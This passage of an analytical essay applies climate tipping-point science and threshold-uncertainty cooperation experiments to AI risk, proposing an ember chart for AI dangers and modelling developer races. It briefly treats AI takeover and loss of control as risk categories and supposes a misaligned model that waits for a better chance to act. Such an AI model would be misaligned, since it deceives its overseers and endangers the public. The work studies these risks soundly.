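Lenton told Grist that the paper misrepresents efforts to clarify the term and could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. In a fuller answer, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Lenton, propose in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* that a true tipping point needs three properties: feedback that amplifies change, a threshold, and persistence afterwards. They measure the feedback by its gain, g:

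next change = g × previous change

If the feedback gain, g, is below 1, each change leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If g is 1 or above, the process keeps itself going. Most thresholds depend on several variables, so they are surfaces rather than points. The Amazon's threshold depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and deforestation, so the critical temperature falls as people clear more forest.

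Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, prefer to define a tipping *event* rather than a threshold. Their test starts with a model in which the system responds in proportion to whatever is pushing it. The system has tipped if a self-amplifying feedback makes it depart from that model and settle into a new pattern for at least as long as the transition took. A tipping event is easier to check for than a hidden threshold, but only after it has happened. They warn that without such a test, tipping theory could fall out of favour, as catastrophe theory did after its supporters applied it too loosely. Perrier's model of AI risk has the same weakness, because it assumes the jump it is meant to explain.

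Lenton's group is right that some systems tip, but a range of 1.4 to 8.0°C can't justify a precise limit, as Kopp's group argues. Early warning signals may not narrow such ranges much, since Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that the usual statistical signals can have other explanations. For AI, the dispute is a reason to avoid calling a line on a chart a tipping point unless someone can name the feedback that would keep the change going.

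### Designing an ember chart for AI

The closest AI counterpart to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report. Its 2026 edition groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and describes the evidence in words rather than colours. Some other work contains parts of an ember chart. The 2025 cyber risk modelling and Greenblatt's guesses about AI takeover each cover three levels of capability, but neither used a panel of experts to place colour changes on a common scale.

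The hardest choice is what to put on the horizontal axis. Training compute is easy to define, and EU law already uses it. But if software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, then after three years developers need only 1/64 as much compute to reach the same capability. A danger that began at 10^25 operations would then begin at about 1.6 × 10^23, and the chart would have to be redrawn even though the danger hadn't changed.

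METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, but it is measured mainly on software tasks, and its estimates for the best models have been very uncertain. Epoch AI's capabilities index covers more kinds of work, so it seems the best of the three for a chart with several categories. For a chart of cyber risk alone, an index of hacking skill would be better.

The categories could be cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control through a takeover, and gradual disempowerment. The last two need separate bars because they might change colour at very different levels of capability. A bar for total risk would be less useful, since one or two categories could account for nearly all of it.

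The judges should include people from outside the AI companies. Company staff know the most about unreleased models, but they have an interest in the answer. Letting judges answer anonymously at first, as in the land report, would make it easier for staff to disagree with their employers. But forcing a consensus could hide the most important information. If half the panel expects high risk between 165 and 170 on the index and the other half expects it between 200 and 205, a single band from 165 to 205 would misrepresent both views, so the chart should show the two groups separately.

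Panel members should also estimate separately the capability level at which severe harm is likely to begin and, supposing that level were known, how much further capability would have to rise before most of that harm was possible. The second estimate distinguishes a sharp threshold from a gradual rise, and the IPCC's method doesn't include it.

A chart can use separate bars to show risk under different levels of safeguards. In its 2019 report on the oceans and ice, the IPCC drew one bar for coastal risk with little extra adaptation and another for coastal risk with as much as possible, such as sea walls and relocation. An AI chart could similarly have one bar for models with their current safeguards and one for models whose safeguards someone has removed. Different levels of defence also need separate bars, because the risk from AI that finds software flaws depends heavily on how many of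 those flaws defenders fix.

### An illustration for cyberattacks

The table below is an illustration, not an expert assessment. It adapts the IPCC's definitions to cyberattacks and uses the record score on Epoch AI's index as the axis. It assumes that leading companies keep their safeguards in place and that defenders patch at their 2026 pace.

| Change in risk | Record score on Epoch's index | Evidence | Confidence |
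|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 137 to 154 | AI did attack work itself in none of the recorded cases in 2024 and 13 in 2025 | Medium |
| Moderate to high | 161 to somewhere above 174 | Models of the Mythos class took over simulated company networks; real attacks had caused no major disaster by November 2026 | Low |
| High to very high | Not placed | No direct evidence | None |

The first range runs from o1-mini's score in September 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro's in November 2025. It is 17 points wide, a little more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. That width mostly reflects the use of yearly totals, so it is almost no evidence of how sharply the risk rose. Many attackers also used free tools and may have relied on models that scored well below the record. If so, the colour should change further to the left.

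The second range starts at 161, the score of Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general release. It extends past 174, the score of Claude Fable 5.2, because the known attacks had not yet caused severe and widespread harm. But five months without a disaster is weak evidence for placing the boundary at a higher score.

A column for biological attacks would be emptier. The error range in the laboratory trial with novices is wide enough to fit either white or yellow. Greenblatt's guesses could fill in a column for takeover, but they come from one person and are tied to the speed of AI research rather than to index scores. Nobody has worked out which scores correspond to a threefold or tenfold speed-up.

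### Where the comparison breaks down

A degree of warming means the same thing now as it did in 2001, but a model's score on an AI capability index can change when the model doesn't. Epoch's revision of GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, moved it by about a fifth of a typical year's progress. Such an index only summarises test scores, so two models with the same score can differ in hacking skill or in how often they ignore their instructions. Temperature leaves out many local details too, but warming helps cause the harm on the chart, such as by melting ice.

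In Abrams's terms, the danger from AI is probably a surface that varies with capability, safeguards, defences, the access people give to AI systems and other factors. Each ember bar shows one slice through that surface. Adding bars for a few levels of safeguards shows more slices, but the number needed grows quickly. Four categories, three levels of safeguards and three levels of defence would already require 36 bars.

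AI capability also rises far faster than an IPCC-style panel could chart its risks. Seven years passed between the IPCC's fourth and fifth main assessments. At 14 points a year, the AI index would rise 98 points in that time, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The highest score rose from 161 to 174 in five months, enough to cross most of a transition before a panel had finished reviewing the evidence. An AI panel would have to meet several times a year, probably with fewer questions, and put an expiry date on each chart.

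The danger also depends on how fast conditions change. The IPCC's 2001 team knew that a temperature axis couldn't show how slower warming gives people more time to adapt. Börner and Dijkstra note that some systems can tip because conditions change too fast, even if they would have survived the same change at a slower pace. An AI capability that arrives over three years gives companies time to fix old software, while the same capability arriving in six months may not. Fudenberg and Koh's gap between capability and safety would therefore be a better axis in principle than capability alone, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure it.

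Unlike ice sheets, people respond to the chart itself. If a panel announced that cyber risk would turn red at a capability score of 180, defenders might patch faster, so that the change came at a higher score. Criminals might start building tools for models at that level, and developers might tune their models to score 179. A forecast that prompted better defences could later look like a false alarm even if it was correct when made.

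AI risk is also harder to reverse than warming. Temperatures can eventually fall, but once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep copies indefinitely. A cyberattack can do its damage within hours, so AI may not allow the long grace period that a slow ice sheet does.

The biggest gap is in the historical record. Scientists can study warm periods in which the Greenland ice sheet shrank, and the IPCC moved its colours partly because of that evidence. No earlier civilisation built AI at this level and left data behind. Small incidents and laboratory tests can help place the change from white to yellow, but placing the change to purple would rest almost entirely on theory and expert judgement.

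## How does knowing a disaster threshold change cooperation?

A chart of AI danger that places the worst threshold somewhere in a wide range could still help people prepare. It might do much less to help rivals hold back together, because each can hope that a little less restraint won't matter. Economists and psychologists have studied this problem with games in which a group loses money unless its members together do enough to avert a disaster. The researchers had climate change in mind, so the threshold in these games is the total effort the group must make.

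### A game with cheap and expensive chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, designed a game for ten players, who stand for countries. Each player can contribute up to ten cheap chips, which stand for ordinary cuts in emissions, and up to ten expensive ones, which stand for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Four amounts define the game:

- cA = €0.10, the price of a cheap chip
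- cB = €1.00, the price of an expensive chip
- b = €0.05, the benefit that every player receives for each chip anyone contributes
- X = €15, the amount that every player loses if the group's total falls short of the threshold

Without the disaster, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns €0.50 to the group, of which its buyer gets only €0.05. Everyone would be better off if all ten players bought all their cheap chips, but each player does better by buying none. Expensive chips would be a waste, since each costs €1.00 and returns only €0.50 to the whole group.

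A known threshold of 150 chips turns the players' decision into a coordination game. The group has only 100 cheap chips, so it also needs 50 expensive ones. An equal share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which costs €6. If the other nine players contribute their shares, a player who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1.00 but loses €0.05 of shared benefit and €15 from the disaster, so contributing is clearly better. It is also stable for everyone to contribute nothing, because no player can supply 150 chips alone.

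### The dividing line

Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies between Qmin and Qmax, with every value equally likely. Call the width of this range W. Inside the range, one more chip raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 1/W, so it lowers each player's expected loss by X/W. It also brings the usual benefit b. An expensive chip is therefore worth its price to the player who buys it if

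b + X/W ≥ cB

which rearranges to

W ≤ X / (cB − b) = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8

If the range is narrower than this, the group contributing Qmax chips and ruling out the disaster is a stable outcome. If the range is wider, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma again, in which each player would rather hold back expensive chips and the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes anything.

| Range of possible thresholds | Width | Return on a €1 chip to its buyer | Return to the whole group |
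|---|---|---|---|
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | €5.50 |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

Even with the widest range, each expensive chip returns twice its price to the group as a whole but only a fifth of its price to the person who buys it.

The formula depends on the size of the loss relative to the net cost of one more unit of effort, so a worse disaster makes more uncertainty tolerable. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, cooperation would be stable even for the range from 100 to 200. The number of players and the middle of the range don't appear in the formula. The formula also doesn't distinguish a sharp but hidden threshold from a loss known to grow by X/W with every missing chip, because a player who cares only about average payoffs has the same incentive in both cases.

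### Results on either side of the line

Barrett and Dannenberg first ran the game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The instructions didn't mention climate change. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and €20 that could only cover losses. After five practice rounds, they played once for real money. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. A computerised spinning wheel resolved any uncertainty at the end.

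With a known threshold of 150, 8 of 10 groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two failures, one player contributed far less than promised. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. That makes sense, because even a €10 loss is far more than the €0.95 a player gains by holding back a chip. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group contributed enough to be sure of avoiding the disaster. One group had a 7% chance of escaping but lost the random draw. With both the loss and the threshold uncertain, three groups had chances of 9% to 20%, but they also failed.

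Barrett and Dannenberg reported two later experiments in 2014. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* added three narrower ranges, with 500 students in total. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* compared a known threshold and an uncertain one with a game that had no disaster, with 300 students in total. The table combines the results, with ten groups in each row.

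| Threshold | Mean group total | Groups and the disaster | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | No disaster possible | 33% |
| 150 | 151 | 8 avoided it | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 were certain to avoid it, 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | None had any chance | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | None had any chance | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

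Groups stopped succeeding when the threshold range widened from 10 to 20, as the formula predicts. But the mean total contribution fell by only about a quarter, whereas the theory predicts a fall to zero. The best group in the 140–160 game contributed 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range. These players cooperated much more than the selfish players in the model, but they still failed because nearly reaching the threshold does nothing to prevent the disaster.

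The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small change in uncertainty can have a very large effect. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because Barrett and Dannenberg varied only the width of the range. Players may treat 145–155 as "about 150" and stop doing so when the range gets wider. A further experiment could test this by keeping the range at 140–160, a width of 20, and raising the loss to €20. The dividing line would then move to a width of about 21, so the formula would predict that groups can succeed.

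The three experiments also share the 20 groups that faced either a known threshold or the range from 100 to 200, so the total is 800 students, not 1,200. If those groups happened to be unusual, every comparison that uses them would be skewed.

### Partial effort against an uncertain disaster

In theory, players should contribute nothing when there is no threshold or a very uncertain one. In practice, the uncertain threshold raised the mean total from 49 chips to 77. Fear of a disaster apparently motivates people even when they don't know where the threshold is. But the extra 28 chips gave each player only €1.40 of shared benefit, while nine of the ten groups were certain to lose €15 per player, and the tenth was almost certain to.

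Players also made most of the extra contributions with cheap chips. With the uncertain threshold, 36% of players gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, and 30% gave none. A quarter bought some expensive chips, but only two players in 100 bought all the expensive chips available to them. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, under which many countries made small cuts in emissions.

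Uncertainty about the threshold also changed why people made pledges. When the threshold was known, 71% of players said they had pledged mainly to show their intentions or build trust. When it was uncertain, 66% said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. More than four in five players in the uncertain case gave less than they had pledged, so a negotiator in that situation can learn very little from generous pledges.

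### When nobody knows the odds

The players in these games knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but experts on a new danger may not know how likely each value is. Economists call this ambiguity.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 300 students in groups of six. Each student had €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, seeing after every round what the others had given. If the group's total ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was one of 13 values between €0 and €240, and how likely each value was. The remaining groups faced ambiguity, because the researchers made sure that nobody in the room, themselves included, knew the odds. In one version, a student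 in another room had scattered 50 balls over a blank grid without knowing why, and their positions set the probabilities.

Groups that knew the threshold contributed €121 on average. Those that knew only the odds contributed €99 to €101, and those that knew neither contributed €83 to €84. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with 4 of the 20 that knew only the odds and 1 of the 20 that knew neither.

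Part of the first drop was sensible. When all 13 values were equally likely, a total of only €100 gave the group the highest expected payoff, because each euro contributed also left less money to protect. Groups in that version averaged €101, close to the best total. When values near the middle were more likely, the best total was still €120, but groups averaged €99, which does look like a failure to coordinate.

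The further drop in cooperation under ambiguity, when players don't know the odds, is less certain. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity was especially harmful, but when they compared each ambiguous version with each version where players knew the odds, no difference in contributions was statistically significant at the 5% level. In an experiment on sharing a natural resource, *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports that groups who knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups who knew its range. Not knowing where the threshold is seems to cause most of the drop in cooperation, and not knowing the odds may add a little.

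Early contributions mattered more when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, groups that gave little at first caught up. In three of the four versions with an uncertain threshold, groups that gave little in the first round usually continued to give little. One group with unknown odds began with €6 and ended with €26, while another in the same version began with €14 and ended with €118. People who couldn't tell how much was enough seem to have based their contributions on what others in their group gave.

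Uncertainty about the threshold can also help cooperation. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which moderate uncertainty raised contributions, or in which uncertainty helped when the group had a lot to gain from reaching the threshold.

### Early warnings

If uncertainty is the obstacle to cooperation, better science might remove it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using nearly the same ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others were first told only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

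| Information about the threshold | Mean group total | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the wide one did not. The narrow warning also seems to have raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, but each row has only ten groups, so a difference that large could still be due to chance.

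Even with the narrow warning, only 20% of groups reached $132, the top of the range and enough to rule out disaster. If all six players contribute $20, the total is $120, the chance of disaster is one half, and each player can expect to take home $11. If each adds another $2, disaster is impossible and each takes home $18. But a player who thinks only of their own payoff stops wanting to add money once the total reaches about $125, and the groups averaged $124. The same gap between private and shared reward produces the dividing line in the chip game, but here it left groups partway up the range instead of at zero.

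A warning can also show that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each condition. Each person had 40 tokens. Some groups faced an easier target averaging 100 tokens, and others a harder one averaging 150. Two other sets of groups started with the easier target and learned halfway through that the threshold was really around 150.

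The warned groups raised their contributions sharply, and nearly all passed 100 tokens. But only 28% reached 150 when the warning gave a range of 135–165, and 36% when it gave 145–155. That was no significant improvement on the 28% among groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start. Under the rules, a group on course for 100 tokens, with 50 in the account at the halfway point, could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

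Surprisingly, among groups that received no warning, uncertainty did not significantly lower contributions when the target was easier. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range of possible thresholds, 50 to 150 tokens, was narrower than in earlier games of this kind. The range was narrow enough that the best total for the group was higher under uncertainty, about 119 tokens instead of 100, so groups that aimed for the best joint result had no reason to give less. Uncertainty may still have done some harm, since 80% of the groups facing it reached 100 tokens, compared with all of the groups that knew the threshold. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

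Only 64% of groups reached the harder target of 150 tokens when they knew the threshold, and 28% did when it was uncertain. The low success rate with a known threshold may be partly because players had less to gain. A player who gives an equal share towards the target keeps 10 tokens if the group succeeds, compared with 20 for the easier target. Someone who gives nothing and suffers the disaster keeps 4. The experiment therefore can't show whether people gave up because the effort was large or because the reward was small.

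### From students to states

The comparisons within these experiments are fairly trustworthy because, in most of them, the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. What players knew about the threshold is therefore the most likely cause of the differences. Groups with a known and affordable threshold did well in Germany, in Australia and online, whether they played once or over ten rounds. Most of the Magdeburg students were cautious about risk, but the cautious ones contributed no more than the others, so the results don't seem to depend on attracting a particular kind of player.

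These numbers can't be applied directly to states. The line at 15.8 depends on the prices in one game, and percentages don't transfer reliably either. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value. Their successful warning put the threshold within 10% of $120, but every group failed in the chip game, where the 135–165 range was also within 10% of its midpoint. The precision that groups need evidently depends on how much it costs to contribute, how much they stand to lose and how often they can respond to one another.

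In applying these results to states, how often players can respond to one another probably matters most. The worst results come from the game played only once. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that under wide uncertainty, groups had almost no chance of avoiding disaster in the single-round game but about a 42% chance in the ten-round games, even though the range of possible thresholds was wider there. Governments watch one another for years and can adjust, so the longer games are likely the better guide. They still omit the inequality between states, and the fact that leaders spend other people's money and may have left office before the disaster comes.

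Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. If a disaster would do far more damage than prevention would cost, the formula implies that states should cooperate under much more uncertainty than students playing for €15. But a loss that leaders have never seen may not feel real to them. In the laboratory, everyone accepts that the threshold exists and that the spinning wheel is fair, and the disaster costs all players the same. States can dispute the science, and a state that expects to suffer less than its rivals has a reason to favour the estimate that would require it to do the least.

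Climate diplomacy closely resembles the games in which players are uncertain about the threshold. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments endorsed a limit of 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to meet it, which Barrett and Dannenberg present as consistent with their results. This is weak confirmation, because their model predicts that countries will also do too little if warming has no threshold. The record therefore can't show that uncertainty about the threshold caused the inadequate pledges.

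Unlike the players, states can also punish one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside the treaty, so countries want to join as long as enough others do. The chip game gives a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be. Contributing would become worthwhile with a fine of €0.20 per missing chip for a range of 140–160, and €0.80 for a range of 100–200. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should worry less about agreeing on a collective target and more about enforcement. Their experiments show that unenforced pledges fail when the threshold is very uncertain, but didn't test whether players would agree to penalties or carry them out.

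## Which shape of AI risk would let rivals coordinate on restraint?

Laboratory games suggest that groups can coordinate on restraint when they know where a catastrophic threshold is, but often fail when it could be anywhere in a wide range. Nobody knows where the threshold for AI would be, or whether the risk has one.

### Hidden steps and slopes

Suppose a disaster would cost a developer X, and it strikes as soon as capability passes a threshold that nobody can locate. If F(c) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below capability c, the developer's expected loss at c is

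X × F(c)

Now suppose there is no threshold, and a model of capability c causes the same disaster with probability F(c), perhaps because a criminal needs luck to succeed with it. The expected loss is still X × F(c). Suppose X = 100 and, in the threshold case, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 60. A developer at 50 then expects to lose 50 in both cases, and each further unit of capability adds 5 to the expected loss. A developer that decides only once and cares only about the average outcome should therefore stop at the same capability in both cases, as in the chip game.

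People who disagree about whether AI danger has a threshold may still agree on how far it is sensible to go. Whether there is a threshold affects that choice once developers can watch what happens and decide again.

### What survival shows

A developer that reaches 50 without a disaster has learned that the hidden threshold lies higher. The chance that the next d units trigger it is now

(F(c + d) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

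In the example, the step from 50 to 51 carried a 5% risk when assessed at the start. After survival to 50, the same step carries a 10% risk, because only ten units of the range remain. Staying at 50 carries no risk.

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) applies this logic to a game in which several users share a freshwater reservoir. Saltwater will ruin it if they draw too much. They don't know how much is too much, but they know that the amount they have drawn so far is safe. If that amount is valuable enough, it is stable for everyone to stay there. Otherwise they can settle on increasing it exactly once and then stopping for good, because splitting the increase into smaller steps wouldn't make it safer and they would learn nothing by waiting. The increase is usually too large, since each user keeps the gain from drawing more but shares the risk. It is also stable for everyone to drain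 the reservoir at once.

Diekert's game offers more hope for restraint than games that people play only once. For AI, the natural limit would be the most capable model already in use, which is about as conspicuous a limit as "no gas". But in Diekert's game, disaster follows as soon as someone crosses the threshold.

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops that assumption. It compares the problem to skating on thin ice that cracks some time before it breaks. In the model, people see only the break. AI could have similar delays, for instance if criminals have already stolen a model's weights or a misaligned model is waiting for a better chance to act.

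Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their latest models crossed the threshold, and that disaster would follow after a random delay averaging two years. If nothing happens for a year, the probability that they crossed it falls to 13%, and after five quiet years it is 2%. A pause without disaster therefore gradually gives developers evidence that their current models are below the threshold. They would not have time to gather that evidence about each new model if they released a stronger one every few months.

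A high chance that disaster is already on its way doesn't always favour caution. Liski and Salanié find that if people can do little to limit the damage, the best plan may be to carry on and enjoy the benefits while they last. If they can limit it, the best plan may be to retreat sharply and expand again once the danger seems to have passed. So two rivals who agree on the odds could still disagree about a pause if they differ on how much they can limit the damage.

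*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between step risks, which spike around a single event, and state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A 2% chance of disaster every year adds up to 18% over ten years, and surviving the first nine doesn't make the tenth any safer. Diekert points out that such a hazard makes disaster inevitable eventually, even if everyone stops. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a mixture, in which passing an unknown tipping point raises the probability of catastrophe. In that case, survival is encouraging evidence about where the tipping point lies, but not proof.

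If AI danger is a continuing hazard, rivals have to use a pause to repair software and improve safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, because growth also brings protective inventions and more wealth to spend on safety. That is a good argument against stopping all technological growth, but a much weaker one against pausing frontier AI, since work on defences could continue during the pause.

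### How steep is steep enough?

A developer that thinks only of itself stops when its own expected loss from one more unit of capability exceeds its gain:

X × f(c) > gain per unit

Here f(c) is the rate at which F rises at c, and X includes the future profits that a disaster would destroy. If a loss of 100 is spread evenly over a width W, each unit of capability adds 100/W to the loss. With a gain of 5 per unit, the developer stops only if 100/W is more than 5, which means W is below 20.

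The table applies this rule to five dangers centred on capability 50. On the slopes, each unit of capability adds the same expected harm, regardless of what has happened before.

| Shape of the danger | Width | Expected loss from the next unit | Where the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known step at 50 | 0 | 100 at the step, 0 elsewhere | Just below 50 |
| Hidden step between 45 and 55 | 10 | 10 or more | 45 |
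| Steep slope from 45 to 55 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Hidden step between 30 and 70 | 40 | 2.5 at 30, rising to 5 at 50 | 50, if it gets there |
| Gentle slope from 30 to 70 | 40 | 2.5 | Nowhere |

The hidden step is especially dangerous in the wide range because the developer keeps going through the first half, where each unit seems worth the risk. By 50, there is an even chance that the developer has already caused the disaster.

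Research helps rivals show restraint if the danger is a step whose location is hidden. If researchers narrowed the range from 30–70 to 45–55 before anyone entered it, a developer would stop at 45. If the danger is instead a slope 40 units wide, even perfect research would only confirm that each extra unit gains a developer 5 and loses it 2.5. Rivals would then need a penalty of more than 2.5 for every extra unit, and tests precise enough to detect one. Such tests would be hard to build, given that Anthropic has had trouble saying whether its own models have crossed the thresholds it set.

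### When one developer can cross the line alone

In the chip game, the danger depended on the group's total effort, and one selfish player could do only limited damage. AI danger may instead depend mainly on the most capable system, whoever builds it. If so, once a rival has moved ahead, catching up adds no danger, provided the second model is as safe as the first.

Suppose developers A and B are level, and each is deciding whether to advance by one unit. The gain of 5 now comes at the rival's expense, so it disappears if both advance. If L = 100/W is the expected loss that the advance brings to each of them, A's payoffs are:

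| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −5 − L |
| A advances | 5 − L | −L |

If B advances, A does exactly 5 better by advancing too, however bad the disaster would be. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too only when L is above 5, which again means a width below 20. The result is therefore a coordination game when the width is below 20 and a prisoners' dilemma when it is above 20.

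The width also determines how much trust the developers need. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A should hold back when

p > 5/L, or p > W/20

If the danger is two units wide, restraint makes sense with only 10% confidence that the rival will hold back. The required confidence rises to 50% at ten units and 95% at 19. More rivals make restraint harder, because any one of them can cross the line. If there are five and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 59%, so restraint makes sense only for widths below about 12 units.

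If the danger instead depended on the two developers' combined work, each advance would add its own L. With a width below 20, A would hold back even if B raced ahead. So the need for trust in this example comes more from one developer's power to endanger everyone than from the shape of the risk.

A lagging firm can catch up without advancing the frontier. In the restrained equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it draws level, while the leader decides when to wait. Laggards should therefore accept a shared ceiling more readily than a freeze, which would lock in the leader's advantage. But a shared ceiling would also leave more companies holding dangerous model weights that someone could steal.

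### Steps, slopes and patience

Fudenberg and Koh's model also shows when a step and a slope have the same effect on competition. Two firms know how far safety has advanced, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. For any mixture of step and slope, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, λ_eff. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing exactly as profitable as it is under the real mixture. They compare racing with pacing, in which the firms advance no faster than safety does:

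- If λ_eff is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between that level and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α measures how fast a firm's profit grows as its own capability increases, and β measures how fast that profit shrinks as the rival's capability increases. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two dividing lines are 0.5 and 1.

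A step to a hazard of 0.9 falls between them. So does a slope on which the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance above safety, since its effective hazard is also 0.9 if the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. If that rate halves, the slope's effective hazard rises to about 1.26, which rules out endless racing. It rises because more patient firms give more weight to the high hazards they would reach later in a race. The step's effective hazard stays at 0.9 because a step is equally dangerous throughout the race.

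Faster safety research also has different effects on the two shapes. Firms that keep to the pace of safety give up less by doing so, because they can still grow quickly. As g approaches 1, a step of any fixed size eventually rules out endless racing, but a gentle slope may never do so, because racing firms then barely outrun safety and stay near the bottom of the slope.

When both outcomes are stable, slowing down alone leaves a firm worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the beginning, but that loss is enough to keep the race going.

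Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the danger is a pure step and internal AI models become public only after a delay. With the numbers above, a step of 0.6 allows pacing only if the delay is below 0.09 time units, while a step of 0.9 allows a delay of up to 0.61. A bigger step makes up for some lack of transparency. But the model assumes that both firms know where safety ends, and AI developers don't know this.

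### Races with no line to stop at

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race with no capability threshold. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Each team can therefore raise its chance of winning by being slightly less careful.

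Suppose the teams' skills vary over the same range as their safety levels, nobody knows any team's skill, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams consider losing only half as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to zero. If they consider it just as bad and everyone's skill becomes known, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Knowing who is ahead may therefore make restraint harder, even though knowing where danger starts can help rivals stop.

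*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a more recent model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if a firm succeeds in building AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches people across nearly all mental tasks). Above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

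### Can a disaster be too big to deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse disaster needn't slow the race at all. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π, and if it goes wrong both players lose D. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

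Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss from disaster appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs and cancels out, so leading beats following whenever V is above I/π. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the players race once AGI is worth 12.5, though deploying it only becomes worthwhile at 37.5. If the disaster is ten times as bad (D = 1,000), deployment only becomes worthwhile at 262.5, but the players still race at 12.5. A player who believes its own safety work is better has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it will deploy first at any positive value of AGI (V), because it believes that doing so protects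 everyone.

The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the most hopeful case, in which the rival would hold back. Tan's follower suffers the disaster because the leader has deployed, as in the column of the earlier table where B advances. The size of the disaster made no difference there either. If the rival would hold back, a player that waits gets zero instead of −(1 − π)D, so the size of the disaster affects the choice again. Tan acknowledges this difference, but treats the rival's acceleration as a given because the race is already under way.

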